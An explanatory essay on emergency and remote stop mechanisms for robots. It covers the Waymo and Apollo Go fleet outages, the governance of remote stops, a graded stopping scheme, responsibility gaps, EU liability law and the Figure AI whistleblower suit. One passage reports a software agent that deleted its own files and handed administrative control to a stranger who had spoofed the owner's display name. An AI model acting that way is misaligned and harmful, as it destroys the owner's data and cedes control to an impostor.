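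The city struggled to get the cars moved. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, GSMinfo reports. Mayor Daniel Lurie personally asked a Waymo chief executive to remove the cars, but his request was not a legal order. He later said he wanted a direct line to the company in such events (San Francisco Standard, 2025). Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

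A fault in the company's own systems can halt a fleet too. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the roads of Wuhan (The Express Tribune, 2026). Apollo Go had about 1,000 cars in the city, and the outage lasted around two hours (Smy, 2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a fault in the company's cloud system. There were no crashes or injuries, but some passengers were stuck on main roads. One pressed the emergency help button several times, but the system ended the call each time. He had to phone customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to the same report.

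Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. The authorities also stopped issuing robotaxi permits. According to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, companies could not add cars, start pilot projects or enter new cities, though Baidu's competitors kept their existing services running. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) adds that three government bodies demanded a full safety review and stronger supervision. The review finished in late June, the authorities gradually resumed issuing permits, and by 3 August Apollo Go was operating again in three districts of Wuhan.

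The permit freeze was a sensible compromise because it stopped the whole industry from growing but halted only the fleet that had failed. The decision to issue permits again is harder to judge. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that neither Baidu nor the government had published details of what caused the failure, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has fixed it.

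### The case against remote stops

If a company can stop its robots over a network, others may learn to stop them too. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found Triton, malware that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it accidentally caused a shutdown. An attacker who could halt 1,000 robotaxis at rush hour might block a city's ambulances without damaging any of the cars. A thief can stop a single robot with a radio jammer, because designers make wirelessly controlled robots halt when they lose the signal. If robots kept moving without a signal, the thief could use the jammer to block a genuine stop command.

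Governments can use a remote stop lawfully but too broadly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It finished restoring access on 1 July. A robot maker that can't halt robots by software version or district would likewise have to stop them all.

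Vendors may have commercial reasons to stop a robot. Cruise never sold its cars to anyone outside the company and its parent, so halting them didn't disable anything a customer owned. But the maker of a household humanoid could disable a robot that a family owns over an unpaid subscription or a repair by an independent workshop, which could leave someone who relies on it unable to get out of bed. If the maker went bankrupt, there might be nobody left to switch the robot back on.

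The usual defence against hackers is authentication, which means checking who sent a command. The check must also establish whether the sender is entitled to order that particular stop. Perez describes a software agent that deleted its own files and gave administrative control to a stranger who had only changed his display name to the owner's. Perez argues that both the check and the stop mechanism should be independent of the system being stopped. The button on a robot's body should need no authentication, because it stops only that robot.

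Some hardware designers propose processors that work only while someone keeps renewing their authorisation. This would make a stop hard to block, but if a fleet of robots used these processors, a failure of the authorisation server would also stop the fleet. Baidu's outage suggests this is a realistic worry.

Authentication doesn't prevent a vendor or government with valid credentials from misusing a remote stop. A local override gives the owner some protection by letting a person beside the robot move it after a remote stop, for example to lower a patient or clear a doorway. But if the override restored normal operation, an owner could use it to keep a defective robot working. It would be safer to allow only slow movement, and only while someone holds down a button. A rule could also forbid vendors from using the safety stop to collect debts.

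A log of each remote stop, with the sender, the robots affected and the reason, would expose abuse afterwards and give an independent reviewer the necessary records. Someone other than the vendor would have to hold a copy. Perez, writing about AI agents, proposes that an emergency order should state its reasons, expire soon unless renewed on fresh evidence, and specify what must happen before operation resumes and who certifies it. Affected parties should get a prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act, the pending US bill, would give a company 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the government five days to answer, while the order stays in force. A company may be able to tolerate a five-day wait, but a patient who depends on a care robot also needs the local override.

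Court review has limits too. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, a federal judge blocked a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt of court. Some rigs left the Gulf of Mexico despite the judge's ruling. A law would protect robot owners better if it limited each order from the start to robots for which there is evidence of a shared defect.

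### A graded scheme

The scheme in the table combines ideas from the cases and arguments above, and no existing law contains all of it. It includes a step between pausing one robot and halting a fleet because California halved Cruise's fleet before suspending it. The 14-day limit is an example.

| Step | Trigger | Who may order it | How to carry it out | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
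| Pause one robot | It is touching, trapping or heading for someone, or a person nearby reasonably fears that it will | Anyone beside it, or its operator remotely | At once, to its safe state | Someone inspects the scene and resets the robot by hand. |
| Restrict a fleet | One serious accident or several near misses that might have a shared cause | Operator, manufacturer or regulator | Lower speeds, fewer robots, quieter routes or human attendants | Logs or tests make a shared cause unlikely. |
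| Halt a fleet | The risk per robot exceeds the cost of stopping it divided by the harm, or the company withholds the evidence needed to tell | Operator or manufacturer at once; regulator by a reasoned order that lapses after 14 days unless renewed | By software version and in stages, with each robot clear of traffic and nobody in its arms | Each robot has the correction, and someone independent of the developer has tested it. |
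| Withdraw a product | The defect survives attempted repairs, or the robot has no acceptable safe state for its task | Manufacturer, or regulator with a right of appeal | End sales and retire existing robots, with time for dependent users to find a replacement | The maker submits a changed design for fresh assessment. |

In the shopkeeper's case, pressing the button pauses one robot and alerts the operator. The operator then restricts the other 999 to walking beside attendants or waiting at the kerb while staff search the logs. If staff find three or more encounters in which other robots with the update stopped properly for a fallen person, the restrictions can end. If they find none, the operator should halt every robot with that update. If the operator refuses to share the logs, the regulator could order the halt without them.

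## Does a stop button keep humans responsible?

When the shopkeeper presses the delivery robot's button, the danger to the pedestrian ends. The pedestrian may still want to know who is to blame, and may want compensation for a broken leg. The red-button proposal is meant to keep humans responsible for what robots do, but blame and compensation depend on different kinds of responsibility.

Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, criticised the British Principles of Robotics for mixing legal obligations with ethical demands. Whether an act is legal doesn't settle whether it is right, or vice versa. The second Principle, which names humans as the responsible agents, asks designers to comply with existing laws "as far as is practicable". Müller pointed out that having obeyed the law only that far is not normally a defence. People and companies are liable for their actions regardless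 of the Principle, and the law determines how.

Blame can also arise where liability doesn't. A stranger who walks past someone trapped under a robot may deserve severe blame without owing anything.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what was happening. On this view, a driver who crashes because of an unforeseeable seizure doesn't deserve blame, and neither does a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the bottle was mislabelled.

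In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines could cause harm for which no human seems to meet these conditions. He called this a responsibility gap. *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (Champagne, 2025) recounts one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns to shorten people's waits. Its manufacturer might be able to prove that the system will eventually settle on the best behaviour, but can't predict or control what a lift will do in a given situation. Blaming the manufacturer for one bad decision then seems unfair, and blaming the lift is pointless.

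A stop button gives the person who holds it only narrow control, because they can end a movement but had no part in choosing it. The knowledge they need to use the button has to come from watching the robot, from training or from alerts.

### Three supervisors

Suppose the delivery company employs remote supervisors, each with a working stop button, and one of its robots is pushing a fallen pedestrian along the pavement.

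One supervisor could not have known that her robot had hit a pedestrian, because her screen showed contact with a kerb, which happens dozens of times a day, and the camera pointed over the pedestrian's body. She could control the wheels but had no reason to stop them, so she doesn't deserve blame. Whoever chose the camera angle might, and so might whoever let the screen present the robot's guess as a fact. The company should have known about the problem if an ordinary test with a dummy on the ground would have exposed it. If no reasonable test would have done so, nobody is to blame, even though the supervisor had a stop button.

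Another supervisor saw the pedestrian and froze for five seconds before pressing the button. He knew of the danger and could press the button, so he comes closest to the proposal's idea of a responsible human. But people often hesitate even with a hand over the button, so a fair judgement would compare him with other trained people in his position. If most of them would have pressed it within two seconds, he might deserve some blame for the extra three seconds, but he would deserve none for the collision itself. If the company had reprimanded him the month before for a needless stop, it would share the blame for his delay.

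A supervisor with twenty robots has a different problem. Say she looks at each camera in turn for 3 seconds, so that she returns to the same one every 60 seconds. If a danger is visible for 10 seconds before somebody gets hurt, the chance that she looks at the right camera at any point during that time is

(10 + 3) / 60 ≈ 22%

However diligent she is, she will miss about 78% of such dangers, compared with about 13% if there were five robots. Alerts could direct her attention, but a robot that mistakes a person for a kerb won't send the right alert.

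The manager who gave her twenty robots could have done this calculation before anyone was hurt, and could have hired more supervisors. The manager therefore had both control and knowledge, despite never touching the button. The law does little to constrain such staffing decisions, since the EU's new machinery rules don't limit how many robots one person may supervise.

### The nearest human takes the blame

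The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the human protects the technology and the company behind it.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to watch the road and take over if necessary. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone. They also found that Uber had an inadequate safety culture and that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to predict her path. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable,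 and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez could have braked and was partly to blame. But the people who designed the car's responses and decided how to supervise its drivers also had control, and none of them was convicted of a crime. A red-button law could make this pattern more common, because after every accident there would be an operator, or even a passer-by, who could have pressed the button.

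Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, describes two ways people have traditionally kept technology in check. Human control works as a "kill switch" when a machine is about to go out of control. Human responsibility works as a "policy lever" because lawmakers can influence a technology through the people liable for it. A mandatory button supplies the kill switch, but the policy lever works only if liability reaches someone who can change how the company designs or uses its robots. Fining the supervisor of twenty robots, for example, does not change the camera angle or the staffing.

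Asaro also gives perhaps the best reason to connect a button with responsibility. Justice requires that people who will be liable for a machine can understand the risk and have some way to manage it. A hospital that must pay for whatever its care robot does could fairly complain if it had no way to stop the robot. For the same reason, the manufacturer owes the hospital an honest account of the robot's known faults, because a button is little use to staff who don't know what to watch for.

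### The decisions before the button

Sharkey (2017), in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, agrees that humans, not robots, are responsible, but objects that the second Principle gives no reasons for saying so. Sharkey's first reason is that morality in humans and other mammals grew out of caring about their own bodies and then about their kin, while a robot doesn't care even about itself and would feel no pain if somebody removed one of its wheels. The second is that robots never become fully independent of the people who design them. In an example Sharkey takes from the computer ethicists Johnson and Miller, a person who holds a door open for someone carrying a package deserves credit, but an automatic door doesn't get praised for opening.

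The argument about caring shows only that the robot isn't responsible and leaves open whether anyone is. The argument about dependence is needed to show that people are. A robot can't take over responsibility for itself as adult children do. This answers the objection that parents shape their children too, yet the law doesn't usually hold them liable for what their adult children do, a point Asaro makes in explaining why learning machines are hard to fit into liability law. In Sharkey's view, letting a robot act unpredictably is still a decision that people and societies make.

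Sharkey concludes that robots should not have roles that require moral judgement, such as deciding when to restrain a child or prevent an older person from doing something risky. A parent could stop a robot nanny after it had wrongly restrained a child, but Sharkey would not have let the robot make that decision.

*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017) argues that if a responsibility gap appears in the future, it will be because people chose to deploy machines without knowing how they would behave. In its example, a robot finds its own way around a hospital to deliver remote care. The engineers are responsible for testing it, the hospital for training the staff who operate it, and the people who buy it for checking that it fits the hospital's procedures.

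Dividing up responsibility in this way is easier if everyone agrees on what the robot's job is. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that judgements of safety depend on how people describe a task, and that a robot's exact task may be hard to identify within a complex system of people and machines. Suppose a nurse who used to lift patients now holds a stop button beside a robot that lifts them. If a patient falls, the manufacturer may say that the nurse was supervising the lift, and the nurse may say that the robot was doing the lifting. Before the robot lifts its first patient, the hospital should settle in writing what the robot's job is and what the nurse's is, because after a fall everyone involved has a reason to prefer one description.

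In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for "meaningful human control". The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or operates the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

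A system can have a stop button and fail both conditions. The delivery robot doesn't track anyone's reasons while it pushes a person along the pavement, although pressing the button makes it respond late to one of those reasons. It fails the tracing condition if no one at the company understands that its robots can mistake people for kerbs. A car that reliably brakes for pedestrians might be under meaningful human control even if nobody can intervene in time. But the theory is hard to turn into a test because a system can meet both conditions to varying degrees. Asaro had already criticized earlier work by the same philosophers for handling the problem ad hoc, without explaining what autonomous agency is. A company can still train and appoint someone who meets the tracing condition without that explanation.

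### Is a gap always a problem?

Peter Königs, another philosopher, accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but thinks they needn't worry us much. According to Champagne, Königs argues that anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led to harm is to blame, however autonomous the machine was. A gap can arise only when nobody did anything wrong, so manufacturers and operators keep their usual reasons to be careful.

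Champagne replies that this position contradicts itself. Anyone who admits there is a responsibility gap has admitted there is a problem, just as a calamity has to bother someone to be a calamity. Blame also deters people from causing harm, but a robot that feels nothing has no reason to fear it. If robots leave us unable to blame anyone, we lose that deterrent.

The argument from the meaning of the words proves little, because although something may be missing when nobody is to blame, that doesn't show how much harm its absence does or whether a remedy would be worthwhile. Champagne's point about deterrence is stronger, and it depends on how autonomous the robots are. On this account, the responsibility gap arises only if a robot is autonomous in a strict sense, something like having free will. If the manufacturer had any say in a robot's particular action, the robot wasn't truly autonomous.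 Champagne accepts that nobody has yet built a robot that is autonomous in this sense.

The delivery robot certainly isn't one. Its mistake came from its training and a software update, and people were responsible for both. Königs is more convincing about such robots, because we can usually identify who was careless. But in the case of the supervisor who saw only a kerb warning, there may be no such person if no reasonable test would have revealed the fault. The pedestrian would then have nobody to blame but could still be entitled to compensation.

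Champagne has also argued, with Ryan Tonkens, that a person could voluntarily accept blame for a robot's actions in advance. Strict liability similarly settles in advance who must pay for harm, but it doesn't require that person's consent.

### When the button is missing or fails

In the EU, manufacturers are strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that first go on sale or into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so both sets of rules will apply for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Member states have to write the new rules into national law, and some are late. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)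 reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

The injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If machinery law requires an emergency stop on a robot's arm and the manufacturer left it out, the court presumes that the robot is defective. It also presumes the causal link if such a defect typically causes that kind of injury. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption, for example by showing that the arm struck too quickly for anyone to have pressed a button.

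A delivery robot's wheels are a harder case, because the EU's emergency-stop clause doesn't cover travel. The pedestrian would have to persuade the court that people are entitled to expect a stop button on a robot that uses the pavement. A red-button requirement would remove that obstacle, and any manufacturer that left out the button would start at a disadvantage in court. This could be the requirement's main contribution to legal responsibility.

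If the robot has a stop button but it doesn't work, the injured person has a fairly strong case. A robot that keeps pushing after someone presses the button is obviously malfunctioning, and under the directive an obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances also creates a presumption of defect. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as an emergency stop button's is, the court must take into account any failure to do so. The company that made the button can be liable alongside the company that made the robot.

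A robot's manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the robot went on sale, perhaps because its owner never replaced a worn contact. This defence fails if the fault lies in software that the manufacturer controls, or in the lack of a safety update that it should have supplied. Earlier law gave manufacturers more room to blame later changes. Manufacturers can also escape liability for defects that are due to compliance with legal requirements, so a badly written red-button law could weaken the responsibility it was meant to protect. If the law required every button to cut the power at once, and a humanoid then toppled onto a child, its manufacturer could argue that the law had made the robot fall.

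The United Kingdom may move in a similar direction. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, has proposed treating software and AI systems as products under British strict-liability rules. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027.

### When nobody presses it

Under the European Union's directive, another person's act or omission, such as failing to press the stop button, doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to someone injured by a defective product. If a software defect made the robot push the pedestrian while a supervisor froze, the manufacturer still owes full compensation. This protects victims from a financial version of the moral crumple zone, in which they could recover only part of their loss from a rich company and would have to seek the rest from its poorly paid operator.

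An injured person's own fault can reduce their compensation. A manufacturer might argue that an injured adult who was conscious and within reach of the button should have pressed it. The argument seems weak if the adult had never seen the robot before and was being pushed along the ground.

If the robot had no defect and the supervisor was careless, the pedestrian needs a negligence claim, which depends mainly on national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament was split in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

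The supervisor's employer would usually have to pay. Asaro illustrates the general rule with a delivery driver, whose employer is liable if the driver hits a parked car on the usual route, but not if the driver has taken the truck to visit a friend. A supervisor who freezes at a desk is plainly at work. The company may itself be negligent if it gave one person twenty robots to watch, or trained nobody to use the button. American employers also have a general duty to remove recognised dangers to their workers, although an injured worker usually claims workers' compensation and can't sue the employer for negligence.

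American courts considered how quickly somebody must stop a machine long before delivery robots existed. In *L.S. Ayres & Co. v. Hicks*, a six-year-old boy fell in an Indianapolis department store and caught his fingers in an escalator. The Supreme Court of Indiana found in 1942 that the store had not been negligent in choosing, building or running the escalator. Cetient's *L.S. Ayres Company v. Hicks* reproduces the passage in which the court also observed that there is no general duty to rescue a person in peril. But Casebriefs' *L S Ayres Co v Hicks* explains that such a duty can fall on an employer, a business that has invited the injured person in, or whoever controls the machine.

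The store therefore had to take reasonable care to stop the escalator once it knew, or should have known, that the boy was trapped. It was liable only for the extra injury that an unreasonable delay caused. According to Past Paper Hero's *L.S. Ayres & Co. v. Hicks*, the court ordered a new trial because the jury had been free to award damages for the whole injury. Two years later, in a Pennsylvania case about a three-year-old on a Pittsburgh store's escalator, which had a stop button at each end, Justice Linn also asked whether the store had stopped the escalator within a reasonable time. If it had, the family had no case, because the injury was purely accidental.

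Under this reasoning, the delivery robot's company would be liable for the seconds its supervisor wasted, even if nobody was at fault for the collision. The button matters because it makes a prompt stop possible, and so makes delay a legal wrong. The old escalator rulings don't bind courts in other states or countries, but they fit the case well. They also match the moral judgement that the supervisor who froze deserved blame for at most three of his five seconds.

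The shopkeeper doesn't employ the pedestrian, didn't invite them in and doesn't control the robot, so in most common-law jurisdictions the shopkeeper could legally watch and do nothing. France and Germany make it a crime not to help someone in an emergency when one could do so without serious danger to oneself. Pressing a button takes almost no effort, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the bystander understood what was happening. In much of the world, then, a public stop button lets bystanders stop a robot but the law doesn't require them to use it.

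Italy's Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September 2026, makes it a criminal offence for a business using high-risk AI to intentionally fail to set up the human oversight the law requires, if the failure endangers life or safety. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* explains that the company itself can face fines and lose its licences. The offence might cover a manager who deliberately assigned no supervisor, but it doesn't seem to cover a supervisor who froze. It won't apply to many delivery robots, because their AI doesn't count as high-risk.

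### When someone presses it wrongly

Suppose a nursing-home visitor mistakes a care robot's attempt to catch a falling resident for an attack and stops the robot, and the resident breaks a hip. In a negligence claim, a court would typically ask what a reasonable person would have done with the same knowledge and as little time to think. The visitor would probably not have to pay. Someone who pressed the button as a prank would be much more likely to have to.

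The robot's manufacturer may also be liable for the same stop. ISO 13850 requires a stop that people can press without thinking, so an injured person could argue that a robot is defective if it collapses onto whoever presses its button. If the robot is defective, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming the prankster. This is a sensible way to assign the risk, because bystanders can press the button without fearing ruinous liability and the manufacturer has a reason to make the robot stop gently. The care robot case is less clear, because if no design could have prevented the fall once the visitor pressed the button, the resident may have no claim against anyone.

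Old cases offer only limited help. In Missouri in 1935, a passenger claimed that an escalator had stopped suddenly and thrown her, and the parties disputed who had to prove whether negligence caused the jolt, according to a court opinion published by Hall Approved. Her claim was about how the escalator stopped, which is closer to a defective stop than to someone pressing the button by mistake.

Needless stops also cost money. The European Union's directive compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to their private property and data. It doesn't cover a warehouse's lost day of work, and courts in many legal systems are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss. The robot's operator will therefore usually bear the cost when someone stops it by honest mistake. That seems fair on a public pavement, since the operator, unlike the passer-by, earns money from the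 robot.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A pending American lawsuit concerns an emergency stop that the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure AI allegedly abandoned. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the suit in federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes Gruendel's allegations. He says the company had no formal safety procedures, incident reports or risk assessments for its robots when he arrived. In a July 2025 test, he calculated that a robot's blow had more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. A malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a refrigerator beside an employee, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. Gruendel says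 he pressed for an emergency stop to protect staff working near the robots, and that the company at first cooperated but then largely abandoned the effort.

Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, days after his most detailed written warnings. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, the company cited a "change in direction". Figure has since said that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims are falsehoods it will discredit in court.

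The suit is about whether the company retaliated against an employee, and it includes no claim by anyone injured by a robot. California law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation, and presumes retaliation if they are dismissed within 90 days of complaining, unless the employer rebuts this. A court could therefore rule for Gruendel without deciding whether the robots needed an emergency stop.

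The case still bears on responsibility because it might reveal what managers knew. If Gruendel's messages to the chief executive contain what he alleges, an employee later injured by one of those robots could use them to show that managers had known of the danger. Written warnings from safety engineers make it much harder for a company to claim that it couldn't have known, and laws against retaliation make engineers more willing to put their concerns in writing.

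### Recorders and names

A stop button leaves very little evidence. A latched button shows that somebody pressed it, but not who pressed it or how long the robot had been pushing by then. In the case of the three supervisors, who deserves blame and who has to pay would depend on those details.

Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, compare robots with airliners, which people trust partly because investigators examine every serious accident thoroughly and in public. They expect robot accidents to need similar investigations, and in an earlier paper they proposed fitting robots with an "ethical black box" modelled on the flight data recorder. The table lists what this recorder and the operator's own files would together have to preserve.

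| Question after an accident | Record that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did anyone press the button, and when? | The time of each press, taken directly from the stop circuit |
| Did the robot stop as designed? | Wheel speeds, motor currents and brake positions before and after the press |
| What could the supervisor have known? | The images and alerts on the supervisor's screen, as they appeared at the time |
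| Could the supervisor have reacted? | The number of robots assigned, competing alerts and hours on shift |
| Who already knew about the fault? | Test results, near-miss reports and written warnings |

Only the first two rows concern the robot's hardware. If a recorder stored only the data in those rows, it would show that the supervisor with twenty robots did not press the button but not why, and people would use it mainly to blame her.

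Even a complete recording might not explain why the robot mistook a person for a kerb. Winfield and Jirotka note that investigators may struggle to follow the logic of a neural network, and that a system that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did in testing. The operator should also keep a copy of the exact software that was running, so that investigators can feed it the recorded images and see whether it repeats the mistake.

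The law gives companies some reason to produce these records. Under the European Union's directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes the product is defective. Mondaq reports that under Italy's decree, a court may treat a claimant's factual allegations as admitted if the other side refuses without good reason to hand over documents such as system logs.

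These rules work less well if the data no longer exists. The EU's machinery rules require certain safety data to be available for only a year, but an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a manufacturer that routinely deleted its logs after 13 months could argue that it had nothing to disclose. Records of any button press or collision should therefore last at least as long as the right to sue.

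Somebody must also answer for what the records show. Under the fifth Principle of Robotics, the person legally responsible for a robot should be identifiable. Müller suggests two corrections: the "person" should be a legal person, which can be a company, and there will often be more than one, because the manufacturer, the seller and the user can all be responsible. A register entry for the delivery robot might therefore name the manufacturer, the company that operates it and that company's insurer.

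A named person at the operating company should decide how many robots each supervisor watches and when a fleet must stop, and should have the authority and budget to act on those decisions. If the company instead names the supervisor on duty, the register will identify someone to blame but omit the manager who assigned her twenty robots.
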